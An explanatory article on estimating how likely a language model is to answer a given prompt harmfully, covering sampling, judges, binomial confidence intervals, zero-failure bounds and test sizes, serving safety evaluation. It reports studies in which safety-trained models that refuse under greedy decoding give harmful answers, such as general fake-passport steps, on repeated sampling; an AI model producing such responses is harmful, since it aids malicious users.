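# Estimating how likely a language model is to answer a given prompt harmfully

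## What a per-prompt harm probability is

The harm probability of a prompt is the chance that a language model gives a harmful response when it receives that prompt once. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse to write a phishing email and then write it when given the same prompt again. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, which makes harmful responses rare for most prompts but seldom reduces their probability to zero. Safety tests have mostly sent each prompt to the model once or a few times, so they are likely to miss harmful responses that occur once in a thousand tries. Estimating the harm probability means sampling many responses to the same prompt and counting the harmful ones.

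Rare responses matter because people send language models billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). At that volume, a one-in-a-million response is routine.

### How a model draws a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

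Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write the rest as a loop. The model computes the distribution over the next token, the software draws one token at random from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the longer text goes back into the model. The loop ends when the draw produces an end-of-text token or when the response reaches a length limit L. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product with one factor per token:

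P(y | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(y_L | prompt, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so sampling one unlikely token near the start ("Sure" instead of "I can't") can change the rest of the response.

Temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. Values below 1 move probability towards the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. As an invented example, suppose only two tokens could open a response, one leading to a refusal and one to compliance, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 6. At temperature 1, the compliant opening has a probability of about 1 in 400. At 0.7 it is about 1 in 5,300, and at 0.5 about 1 in 163,000. Nazeri and colleagues observed the same effect with a real model and a single prompt. They saw no harmful responses at temperature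 0.7 and four at 1.0.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. (This p is not the harm probability.) Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero, which can make some harmful responses impossible.

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. It is the limit of sampling as the temperature goes to zero, and in principle it gives the same response every time. But according to Anthropic's *migration guide* for its Claude models, temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, and Claude Opus 4.7 and its successors return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Evaluators outside the company therefore can't request greedy decoding from those models through the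 API and have to sample at the default settings.

Some evidence suggests that a model's responses to the same prompt still vary at temperature 0. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran GPT-4o and three open models on about 90 safety prompts at that setting, first with 3 responses per prompt and then with 100. The longer run found failures in many more risk categories. If decoding had been exactly repeatable, the extra responses would have been copies and revealed no new failures, although some of the difference may come from the judging.

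### From a response to a 0 or a 1

Defining a probability of harm requires a rule for what counts as harm. The judge applies that rule to a response and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, or a human moderator, and they treat it as a black box in their mathematics.

Angell and colleagues graded responses with a small language model that the StrongREJECT team had trained to grade answers to its benchmark of harmful requests. The grader scores how much a response would actually help a malicious user, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. One of their prompts asked how to make a fake passport from everyday materials. A flat refusal scored 0. A response that warned about the legal penalties and then listed general steps "for educational purposes"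 scored 0.75, so it counted as harmful. With a cut-off of 1.0, it would have counted as not harmful, and the prompt's harm probability would have been lower for the same model.

The choice of definition can matter a lot. Broadwater computed failure rates at temperature 0 under several definitions. When he counted only responses labeled "harmful", Gemma 3N E4B, a small open model from Google, had a failure rate of 5.4%, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had a rate of 1.3%. When he also counted responses that merely failed to refuse, the rates rose to 19.5% and 1.7%, so Gemma's rate went from about four times GPT-OSS's to about eleven times.

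With a judge in place the definition is short. Write H for the label of one random response. Then the harm probability p is the mean of H:

p = P(H = 1) = the sum of P(y | prompt) over all responses y that the judge labels 1

Nazeri and colleagues define p this way for a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues call the same quantity query-risk, and Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) call it harmful reachability in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*.

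Nobody can compute the sum directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens it has about 10^470 terms.

The harm probability p depends on the prompt, the judge and the sampling configuration. The sampling configuration is everything the evaluator holds fixed while sampling: the model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message), the temperature, any token truncation and the length limit. Nazeri and colleagues assume that a response stays harmful once it becomes harmful. Under that assumption, a longer limit can raise p but never lower it. Defaults can also change without showing up in the evaluator's code. According to Anthropic, a request that leaves the thinking setting blank runs without a reasoning phase on Claude Opus 4.8 but with one on Claude Opus 5, so changing the model name also changes whether the model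 reasons before answering. A reworded prompt is a new prompt with its own harm probability.

### Repeated samples as coin flips

Hold the prompt, judge and configuration fixed and send the prompt n times, each time in a fresh conversation. Every response gives a label of 0 or 1, and every label has the same probability p of being 1. Statisticians call such a series Bernoulli trials. It is the model for flips of a biased coin, here a coin that almost always lands on "refused". The number of harmful responses x then follows the binomial distribution:

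P(x harmful out of n) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n responses are the harmful ones. The average count is np, so x/n is the natural estimate of p. This procedure is plain sampling; papers often call it naive Monte Carlo.

Each trial is one whole response. Tokens within a response depend heavily on one another, but the binomial model only requires different responses to be independent. Broadwater calls even this a practical approximation, since a shared server can make responses depend on one another.

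### Three probabilities that share a name

Papers on rare harmful behaviour use similar words for three different numbers, and the difference lies in what they treat as random.

The harm probability p is the probability that a randomly sampled response to a fixed prompt is harmful. One can instead make decoding deterministic, so that each prompt has exactly one response, and ask how likely a prompt drawn at random from some population is to trigger a harmful response. Angell and colleagues place the work of Wu and Hilton (2024) in this second category. If both the prompt and the response are drawn at random, the probability of a harmful response is the average of p over the population of prompts.

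Two hypothetical models, given the same 100 prompts, show how much these can differ. Model A always complies with one prompt and never with the other 99. Model B complies with each prompt 1% of the time, and its greedy response is always a refusal.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability p of each prompt | 1 for one prompt, 0 for the other 99 | 0.01 for all 100 |
| Share of prompts with a harmful greedy response | 1% | 0% |
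| Chance that a random prompt and a random response give harm | 1% | 1% |

Averaged over prompts and responses, the models are equally safe. B looks safer in a greedy test. Only the per-prompt probabilities show that a user who keeps asking will never get a harmful response from A on 99 of the prompts, but will eventually get one from B on any prompt.

### Why one response misleads

A single response is either harmful or not, but p can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If p is 0.05, a test of one sampled response will find no harm 95% of the time. A greedy response is arguably worse, because greedy decoding always takes the same path through the tokens. Repeating it adds no information, and it leaves out the probability of every other path.

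Kapoor and colleagues estimated the probability of harmful output along those other paths. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and four small open models that all refused every request under greedy decoding. They followed the most likely alternative tokens at each step and added up the probability of the continuations that a judge model rated harmful. The total was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models, and 0.211 for Mistral-7B, a difference that greedy decoding did not reveal. These numbers are only a rough guide to p, because the team followed at most two tokens per step for eight steps, so the judge rated only the openings of answers. But that limitation is unlikely to explain the hundredfold gap between Llama and Mistral.

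Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 StrongREJECT prompts in their plain form, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's training). Each model answered each prompt once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.0, or more than three million sampled responses per model. They then counted the prompts with at least one harmful response.

| Model | Greedy, one response | After 10,000 samples |
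|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, 0.3% is 1 of the 313 prompts, and 17.9% is 56. The ranking of the models can also change with the number of samples. With few samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples it gave harmful responses to more.

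All five are small open models that answer without a reasoning phase, so the percentages are weak evidence about the large commercial systems of 2026. The right-hand column is also sensitive to judge error, because one false alarm in 10,000 responses is enough to add a prompt to the count. The method and the warning about single responses still apply to the commercial systems.

### Exposure: the chance of at least one harmful response

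A harm probability of 0.0001 sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how many times people send the prompt. One attempt avoids harm with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one harmful response in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p = 0.0001 and N = 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (0.9999)^10,000, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at about 6,900 attempts.

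| Harm probability p | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

The figure of 63% recurs whenever Np = 1 and p is small, because the formula is then close to 1 − e^(−Np), which is 0.632. Np is the average number of harmful outputs, and it approximates the probability of at least one only while it is well below 1. Angell and colleagues use it outside that range. In their example, a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and they treat the chance of at least one harmful output as roughly Np = 1. The chance on a given day is about 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without any harmful output.

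By the same arithmetic, with 10,000 samples, a prompt with p = 0.0001 had a 63% chance of being counted in the right-hand column, and one with p = 0.00001 had a chance of about 10%. So the column mostly counts prompts with a harm probability of around one in 10,000 or more. With 100,000 samples, the figure would be higher for every model not already at the maximum.

It also suggests how the ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts grows. If one model has p = 0.01 on 5% of prompts and zero on the rest, and another has p = 0.0001 on every prompt, then after 100 attempts per prompt we should expect a harmful response on about 3% of the first model's prompts and 1% of the second's. After 10,000 attempts, the expected shares are 5% and 63%. A similar effect may explain why two studies ranked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B differently. Kapoor and colleagues found less harmful probability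 in the Llama model, but after 10,000 samples it had given harmful responses to more of Angell and colleagues' prompts than the Qwen model had. This explanation is a guess, because the two teams used different prompts and judges.

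## Confidence intervals from a count of harmful responses

Suppose a model gives 3 harmful responses in 100 samples of one prompt. The natural estimate of the harm probability p is 3%, but other values of p could easily produce the same count. If p were 1.5%, 19% of such experiments would give three or more harmful responses, and if p were 6%, 14% would give three or fewer. A confidence interval gives a range of values for p that are reasonably compatible with the count.

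### What 95% confidence promises

The 95% describes the procedure that produces the interval. If a thousand laboratories each drew 100 responses to the same prompt under the same sampling configuration, and each computed an interval from its own count, the intervals would differ but p would be the same. About 950 of the intervals should contain p. The share that actually does is the procedure's coverage, and it can be well below 95%.

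*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people often misread the 95% as the probability that p is inside the interval a laboratory has calculated. Once the interval is calculated, p is either inside or outside it. A 95% Bayesian credible interval can be read that way, because it starts from a prior (a distribution describing what one believes about p before sampling) and updates it with the count.

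Both kinds of interval account only for random variation in sampling. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as harmful, more samples will only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The evaluator also has to fix n in advance. Nazeri and colleagues plotted a 99% interval for one prompt as the responses came in, and its ends jumped when harmful responses arrived. An evaluator who watches such a plot and stops when the interval looks favorable will get an upper end that is too low more often than the stated error rate allows.

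### Four intervals for 3 harmful responses in 100

Over repeated experiments, the estimate p̂ = x/n has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). When n is large and p isn't close to 0 or 1, the distribution of p̂ is close to normal (a bell curve), by the central limit theorem. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within z = 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

The Wald interval is the one in most textbooks. It uses the normal approximation and puts the estimate p̂ in place of the unknown p in the standard deviation:

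p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 3 in 100 the square root is 0.0171, so the interval is 0.03 ± 0.033.

The Wilson interval also uses the normal approximation but leaves the true p in the standard deviation. It contains every p that lies within z of its own standard deviations from the estimate, that is, every p for which (p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n. Solving this quadratic for p gives

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

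The interval reaches further above 3% than below it because the standard deviation of the estimate is larger when p is larger. It is 2.8 percentage points at p = 8.5% and 1.0 at p = 1.0%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the normal approximation and works from the binomial distribution itself. Its upper end is the p at which x or fewer harmful responses would have a probability of exactly δ/2, which is 2.5% for a 95% interval. Its lower end is the p at which x or more would have that probability. Software finds both ends from the beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters a and b. If B(q; a, b) is the value that a beta-distributed number falls below with probability q, the ends are

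lower = B(δ/2; x, n − x + 1) and upper = B(1 − δ/2; x + 1, n − x)

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. Its prior is the beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, a standard choice for someone with no particular information about p. After x harmful responses in n, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point:

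lower = B(δ/2; x + ½, n − x + ½) and upper = B(1 − δ/2; x + ½, n − x + ½)

These parameters lie halfway between the two pairs in the Clopper-Pearson formula, so the Jeffreys interval always fits inside the Clopper-Pearson one.

| 95% interval for 3 in 100 | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.3% | 6.3% |
| Wilson | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.6% | 8.5% |
| Jeffreys | 0.9% | 7.8% |

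Three of the methods roughly agree. Wald gives an impossible negative value at one end and the most reassuring value at the other.

### Why Wald fails when harm is rare

The upper end of the Wald interval is a more serious problem than the negative lower end, which one can replace with zero. When an experiment happens to produce few harmful responses, the estimate is too low, and the interval is also too narrow because the Wald method computes the standard deviation from the estimate. With no harmful responses, the interval shrinks to the single point zero.

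Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the Wald interval contains p. For any fixed n, this coverage falls towards zero as p does. If p is far below 1/n, nearly every experiment yields no harmful responses, and the interval is then just zero, which doesn't contain p.

A larger sample doesn't reliably bring coverage closer to 95%. For p = 0.005, Brown and colleagues found that the coverage of the nominal 95% interval climbs slowly to 94.5% at n = 591 and then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. The drop occurs because an experiment with exactly one harmful response gives an interval with an upper end of about 2.958/n, which is just above 0.005 for 591 samples and just below it for 592. About 15% of experiments get exactly one harmful response, and at n = 592 their intervals no longer contain p. Coverage then recovers to 94.8% at n = 953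 and falls to 85.2% at n = 954.

Textbooks usually say to use Wald only if np is at least 5, or at least 10, but nobody can check this without knowing p, and Brown and colleagues showed that coverage can be too low even when the rule is met. If np is at least 10, the worst coverage stays at or below about 93% even as n grows without limit. If np is only required to be at least 5, it stays at or below 87.5%. They recommended Wilson or Jeffreys for 40 samples or fewer. For larger samples, they found both very similar to a third method, Agresti-Coull, which they preferred because it is simpler. At 95% confidence, Agresti-Coull amounts to adding two harmful and two harmless responses and then applying Wald.

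The Wald interval is narrow near zero, which can be mistaken for precision. A follow-up paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002), found that three alternative intervals are shorter than Wald on average except when p is near 0 or 1, where Wald's coverage falls far below the nominal level.

### The same problem in language model evaluations

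Researchers who put error bars on language model benchmarks mostly use the Wald formula or its relatives. Bowyer and colleagues argue against this practice for small benchmarks. They tested several interval methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how many of each method's intervals contained the true rate.

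With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they covered it less often. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data thousands of times, also covered it less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to 95% coverage at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

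The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over success rates that mostly lie far from 0 and 1, so it can understate the shortfall for rare harm. For a prompt with a harm probability of 1% and 100 samples, Wald's coverage is 63%, because 37% of experiments produce no harmful response. The "few hundred datapoints" in the paper's title is not a safe threshold for rare harm, since 592 samples were not enough at a harm probability of 0.5%.

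Bowyer and colleagues expect some readers to object that the normal approximation works well when its assumptions hold. They agree, but reply that it is hard to tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the better methods take a line or two of code and perform no worse on large samples. They also expect the objection that a Bayesian interval depends on its prior, so they reran the simulations with success rates that didn't follow the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals generally covered at least as well as the normal approximation, although with little data they were sometimes too wide. None of the fixed rates they tried was closer to 0 or 1 than 5%, so the simulations are weak evidence about a prior's effect when harm occurs once in ten thousand responses. At such low rates, the prior matters if x is very small, because a uniform prior acts like one extra harmful response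 in the data and the Jeffreys prior acts like half of one.

### The Clopper-Pearson guarantee and its price

Clopper-Pearson is the only one of the four intervals whose coverage never falls below the stated level, whatever p and n are. It is constructed so that a low count puts the upper end below p in at most 2.5% of experiments, and a high count puts the lower end above p in at most another 2.5%.

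Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. Counts are whole numbers, so the probability of an unusually low count goes up in steps and can rarely equal 2.5% exactly. Clopper-Pearson never lets it exceed 2.5%, so the actual error rate is usually lower than the permitted one. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, computed the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for p = 0.1 and 30 samples, and found 99.2% for Clopper-Pearson, 97.4% for Wilson and 80.9% for Wald. Bowyer and colleagues, like many statisticians, prefer Wilson because of Clopper-Pearson's extra width.

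Their preference makes sense when the goal is to describe a model as accurately as possible. But Wilson's coverage is right only on average, and it drops at some values of p very close to zero. When p is just below 0.18/n, a single harmful response puts Wilson's lower end above p, and the coverage falls to about 84%. With 10,000 samples, that happens for harm probabilities just under 18 in a million. The error makes the model look worse than it is, so it is less dangerous than Wald's, but it would matter to someone who uses the lower end to show that a model is unsafe.

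### Which bound a safety claim needs

A claim that a model is safe on some prompt has the form "the harm probability is at most U". Only an upper bound can support it. A two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% error rate between the ends and spends half of it on a lower end that the claim doesn't use. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% into the upper end:

U = B(1 − δ; x + 1, n − x)

If 3 of 100 responses are harmful, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the probability of a harmful response is 7.6%. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 8.5%, which is also a valid upper bound, with 97.5% confidence. To claim that the probability is at least some value, an evaluator needs a lower bound, which is 0.8% here at 95% confidence. The evaluator should decide which of the two claims to make before counting, because choosing the more striking bound afterwards raises the error rate.

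The choice of method matters more for one-sided bounds. Brown and colleagues note that the binomial distribution's skew causes larger errors in one-sided intervals, because errors at the two ends can no longer offset each other. For 3 harmful responses in 100, the one-sided Wilson upper bound (z = 1.645) is 7.3%. But a prompt whose harm probability was exactly 7.3% would produce three or fewer harmful responses 6.2% of the time, which is more than the permitted 5%, so the bound falls slightly short of its stated 95% confidence. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the better choice for a published safety claim.

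### Bounds on what a model might output

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) builds an evaluation method around this one-sided bound. Its main application is unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. The method computes a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, at 99% confidence, on the probability that the model's next response leaks that knowledge. Most of the experiments used 1,024 responses per prompt.

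One test case was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding, it appeared to have forgotten. With sampling, the upper bound on the leak probability exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. With 1,024 samples, a bound of 10% corresponds to about 80 observed leaks, or 8% of the responses, so these leaks are real. An upper bound above zero wouldn't be enough to show that a model leaks, because the bound is above zero even for a model that never does.

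Scholten and colleagues then applied the method to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, using three small open models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B). The models generally looked robust under greedy decoding, but the bounds showed that none was robust under sampling. The team used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, so the bounds hold for that setting and might be too low for a system that samples from the full distribution. Each bound also has a 1% error rate, so one should expect up to one wrong bound over 100 prompts.

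Some judges return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. For these, Scholten and colleagues use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores can stray from the true one. With confidence 1 − δ, and for every cut-off s at once,

P(score > s) ≤ (share of sampled responses that score above s) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

An evaluator can therefore choose the cut-off after seeing the results. But the added term doesn't shrink when harm is rare. With 1,024 samples and 99% confidence it is 4.7 percentage points, so the bound can never fall below 4.7%. If 3 of the 1,024 responses scored above the cut-off, the inequality would give a bound of 5.0%, while Clopper-Pearson with a cut-off fixed in advance would give 1.0%. If the judge uses only a few scores, the evaluator can still choose the cut-off afterwards and get a tighter bound by computing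 a Clopper-Pearson bound for each cut-off and splitting the error rate among them. A judge with five possible scores has four useful cut-offs, so each bound uses a quarter of the 1% error rate. The four bounds then hold together with 99% confidence, and the bound for a cut-off that 3 responses exceed is 1.2%.

### Precision relative to the harm probability

Even large samples can leave a lot of uncertainty. If 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018. This interval is little more than a tenth of a percentage point wide, but its upper end is nearly four times its lower end. A developer who expects a million uses of the prompt therefore can't tell whether to prepare for about 480 harmful responses or about 1,800.

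McGrath and Burke argue that for rare events the margin of error (half the width of the interval) should be stated relative to p. A margin of 0.05 may be acceptable if p is 0.1, but it is useless if p is 0.001. They illustrate the problem with a fixed margin by using 0.0004 for every p, with a sample of 6 million. If p is 0.1, the Wald interval runs from 0.0996 to 0.1004, which is far more precise than most studies need. If p is one in a million, the interval runs from 0 to 0.000401. Its coverage is still 93%, but its upper end is about 400 times the true value.

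McGrath and Burke recommend a relative margin (the margin of error divided by the estimate) between 0.1 and 0.5, and regard anything above 1 as unacceptable. Three harmful responses in 100 give a Clopper-Pearson relative margin of about 1.3, which is unacceptable by this standard. Ten in 10,000 give about 0.68, which they would consider acceptable but above the recommended range.

For small p, the relative margin is roughly 1.96/√x. It depends on the number of harmful responses, x, and hardly at all on the number of samples, so 10 harmful responses in a million samples give the same nearly fourfold range as 10 in 10,000. A relative margin of 0.5 takes about 15 harmful responses, and one of 0.1 takes about 380. When harm is rare, a precise estimate therefore takes many samples, and this formula is the starting point for deciding how many to draw.

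Wald intervals can fall below the true harm probability too often for safety work, even when the relative margin is 0.5 or less. McGrath and Burke also conclude that Wald, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Agresti-Coull perform about equally well at those margins. In one of their own cases, p is one in a million and n is 15 million, so an experiment produces 15 harmful responses on average. Wald's coverage in that case is only 91.9%, against 94.9% for Wilson and 96.3% for Clopper-Pearson. The whole Wald interval lies below the true harm probability in about 7% of experiments and above it in only about 1%.

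## What zero harmful responses shows, and how many samples to draw

If an evaluator samples 100 responses to a prompt and none are harmful, the estimated harm probability p is zero. The true value may well be higher, but a clean run (one with no harmful responses) rules out large values of p, and the number of samples determines which values it rules out.

### The zero-failure bound

The probability that n independent responses are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The zero-failure bound U is the value of p at which this probability equals the permitted error rate δ:

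(1 − U)^n = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For any p above U, a clean run has a probability below δ. This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound with x = 0.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − U) = ln δ. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is close to −ln(δ)/n. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so p is at most about 3/n after n clean samples. This is called the rule of three. The approximation is always slightly above the exact bound, so it is cautious.

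| Clean samples n | 95% bound | Rule of three | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 36.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% | 0.046% |

Statistical software often reports about 3.7/n instead, because it computes a two-sided interval and allows only 2.5% error at the upper end (−ln(0.025) is 3.69). With no harmful responses, the lower end is zero and can't be too high, so the other 2.5% goes unused. In *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, GraphPad therefore tells users of its statistics program that the "95%" interval really has 97.5% confidence.

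The rule became well known in medicine through Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one such series.

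### What three or five clean samples show

Safety tests of language models are often smaller than those surgical series. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test with three samples per prompt, in which 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. After three samples with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 63%. The test also ran at temperature 0, where responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the three samples may provide even less information than that bound implies.

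A few samples can be enough to tell whether most responses to a prompt are harmful. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three samples per prompt, because three were enough to match the majority label of 20 responses at least 95% of the time. But if 10% of responses to a prompt are harmful, the majority label is safe, and three samples will include no harmful response 73% of the time.

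In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, first with five samples per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts had no failures in the first run, but 790 of these (16.0%) failed at least once in the second. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share was 3.8%. The overall rate of unsafe responses hardly changed between runs (7.50% and 7.54% for Qwen). Five samples per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the benchmark average, but they made many individual prompts look safer than they were.

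Their judge found 76% of the failures in 200 responses that one of them also labeled by hand, and 81% of the responses it flagged were real failures. False alarms may therefore account for some of the 790 prompts. Missed failures weaken a clean result, because the zero-failure bound only covers harm that the judge would detect. If a judge detects a share s of harmful responses, the bound on actual harm is U/s. At 76%, the rule of three's bound rises from 3/n to about 4/n, where n is the number of responses sampled.

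### A Bayesian answer depends on the prior

A Bayesian analysis of a clean run gives a distribution for p. With a uniform prior, the updated distribution after n clean samples is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and n + 1. Its 95th percentile is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or about 3/(n + 1), which is close to the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior gives a beta distribution with parameters ½ and n + ½, whose 95th percentile is about 1.9/n.

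Both belong to a family of symmetric beta priors with both parameters equal to a. As a gets smaller, the prior puts more of its probability near 0 and 1. A clean run eliminates the part near 1 and leaves the part near 0. Here is what three such priors give after 1,000 clean samples:

| Prior | 95% point for p | Mean of p | Chance of harm in the next 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1) | 0.30% | 0.10% | 50% |
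| Jeffreys (a = ½) | 0.19% | 0.05% | 29% |
| a = 0.1 | 0.058% | 0.01% | 7% |

The data are the same in every row. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that no prior is really uninformative when the event has never occurred. They also point out that symmetric priors give p a 50% chance of being above one half, which is absurd for most rare events. This would also be absurd for most prompts that a safety-trained model usually refuses.

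They recommend a prior based on actual knowledge. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue visible on X-rays) and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they chose a prior with that mean and a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. Combining this prior with the 167 results gives a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.11%. For a language model, results from similar prompts could supply the prior. The lower figure depends mostly on the prior, so it has little support if a new jailbreak makes the prompt unlike the earlier ones. The rule-of-three bound still holds in that case. A published safety claim should therefore rest on the rule-of-three bound, and a Bayesian estimate is more useful for internal decisions such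 as where to test next.

Using an upper bound as an estimate can also mislead. The newborn daughter of one of the three researchers was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% when they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% when they used the average rate from their own prior and the data. Similarly, if a judge has never raised a false alarm, an evaluator who assumes a false-alarm rate of 3/n will underestimate the chance that a flagged response is harmful.

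### Ruling out a harm probability and measuring one

To plan a test, solve the zero-failure formula for n. Ruling out harm probabilities above p₀ takes

n = ln(δ)/ln(1 − p₀), or about 3/p₀ at 95% confidence,

clean samples. Measuring p takes more. A margin of plus or minus 50% requires an average of 15.4 harmful responses, and therefore about 15.4/p samples.

| Harm probability | Clean samples to rule out anything higher | Samples to measure it to ±50% |
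|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | about 1,500 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 15,400 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 154,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 15.4 million |

Measuring the probability of a harmful response takes about five times as many samples as ruling out a probability that high, and narrowing the margin of error to 10% would multiply that number by 25. Angell and colleagues used 313 StrongREJECT prompts. Ruling out a probability above 0.0001 on each prompt would take 9.4 million responses per model, about three times as many as they drew.

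The middle column assumes that the run stays clean, which is unlikely unless the true p is far below p₀. Suppose a developer wants to rule out p above 0.001 and the true value is half that. A run of 2,995 samples will be clean only 22% of the time. If the true value is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A larger test that tolerates a few harmful responses is easier for a safe model to pass, at the same 5% risk of passing a model at the limit:

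| Harmful responses allowed | Samples | Chance of passing if p = 0.0005 | Chance of passing if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 99% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before sampling.

### Choosing the target from expected traffic

The right p₀ depends on how often people will send the prompt. If the developer expects N uses and accepts a chance r of at least one harmful response, p₀ has to satisfy (1 − p₀)^N = 1 − r. For a prompt with 10,000 uses a year and r = 10%, p₀ is about 0.0000105, and ruling out a higher probability takes about 284,000 samples with no harmful responses.

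Combining this equation with (1 − p₀)^n = δ makes p₀ drop out:

n/N = ln(δ)/ln(1 − r)

| Accepted chance of any harm in N uses | Clean samples needed per expected use |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 298 |

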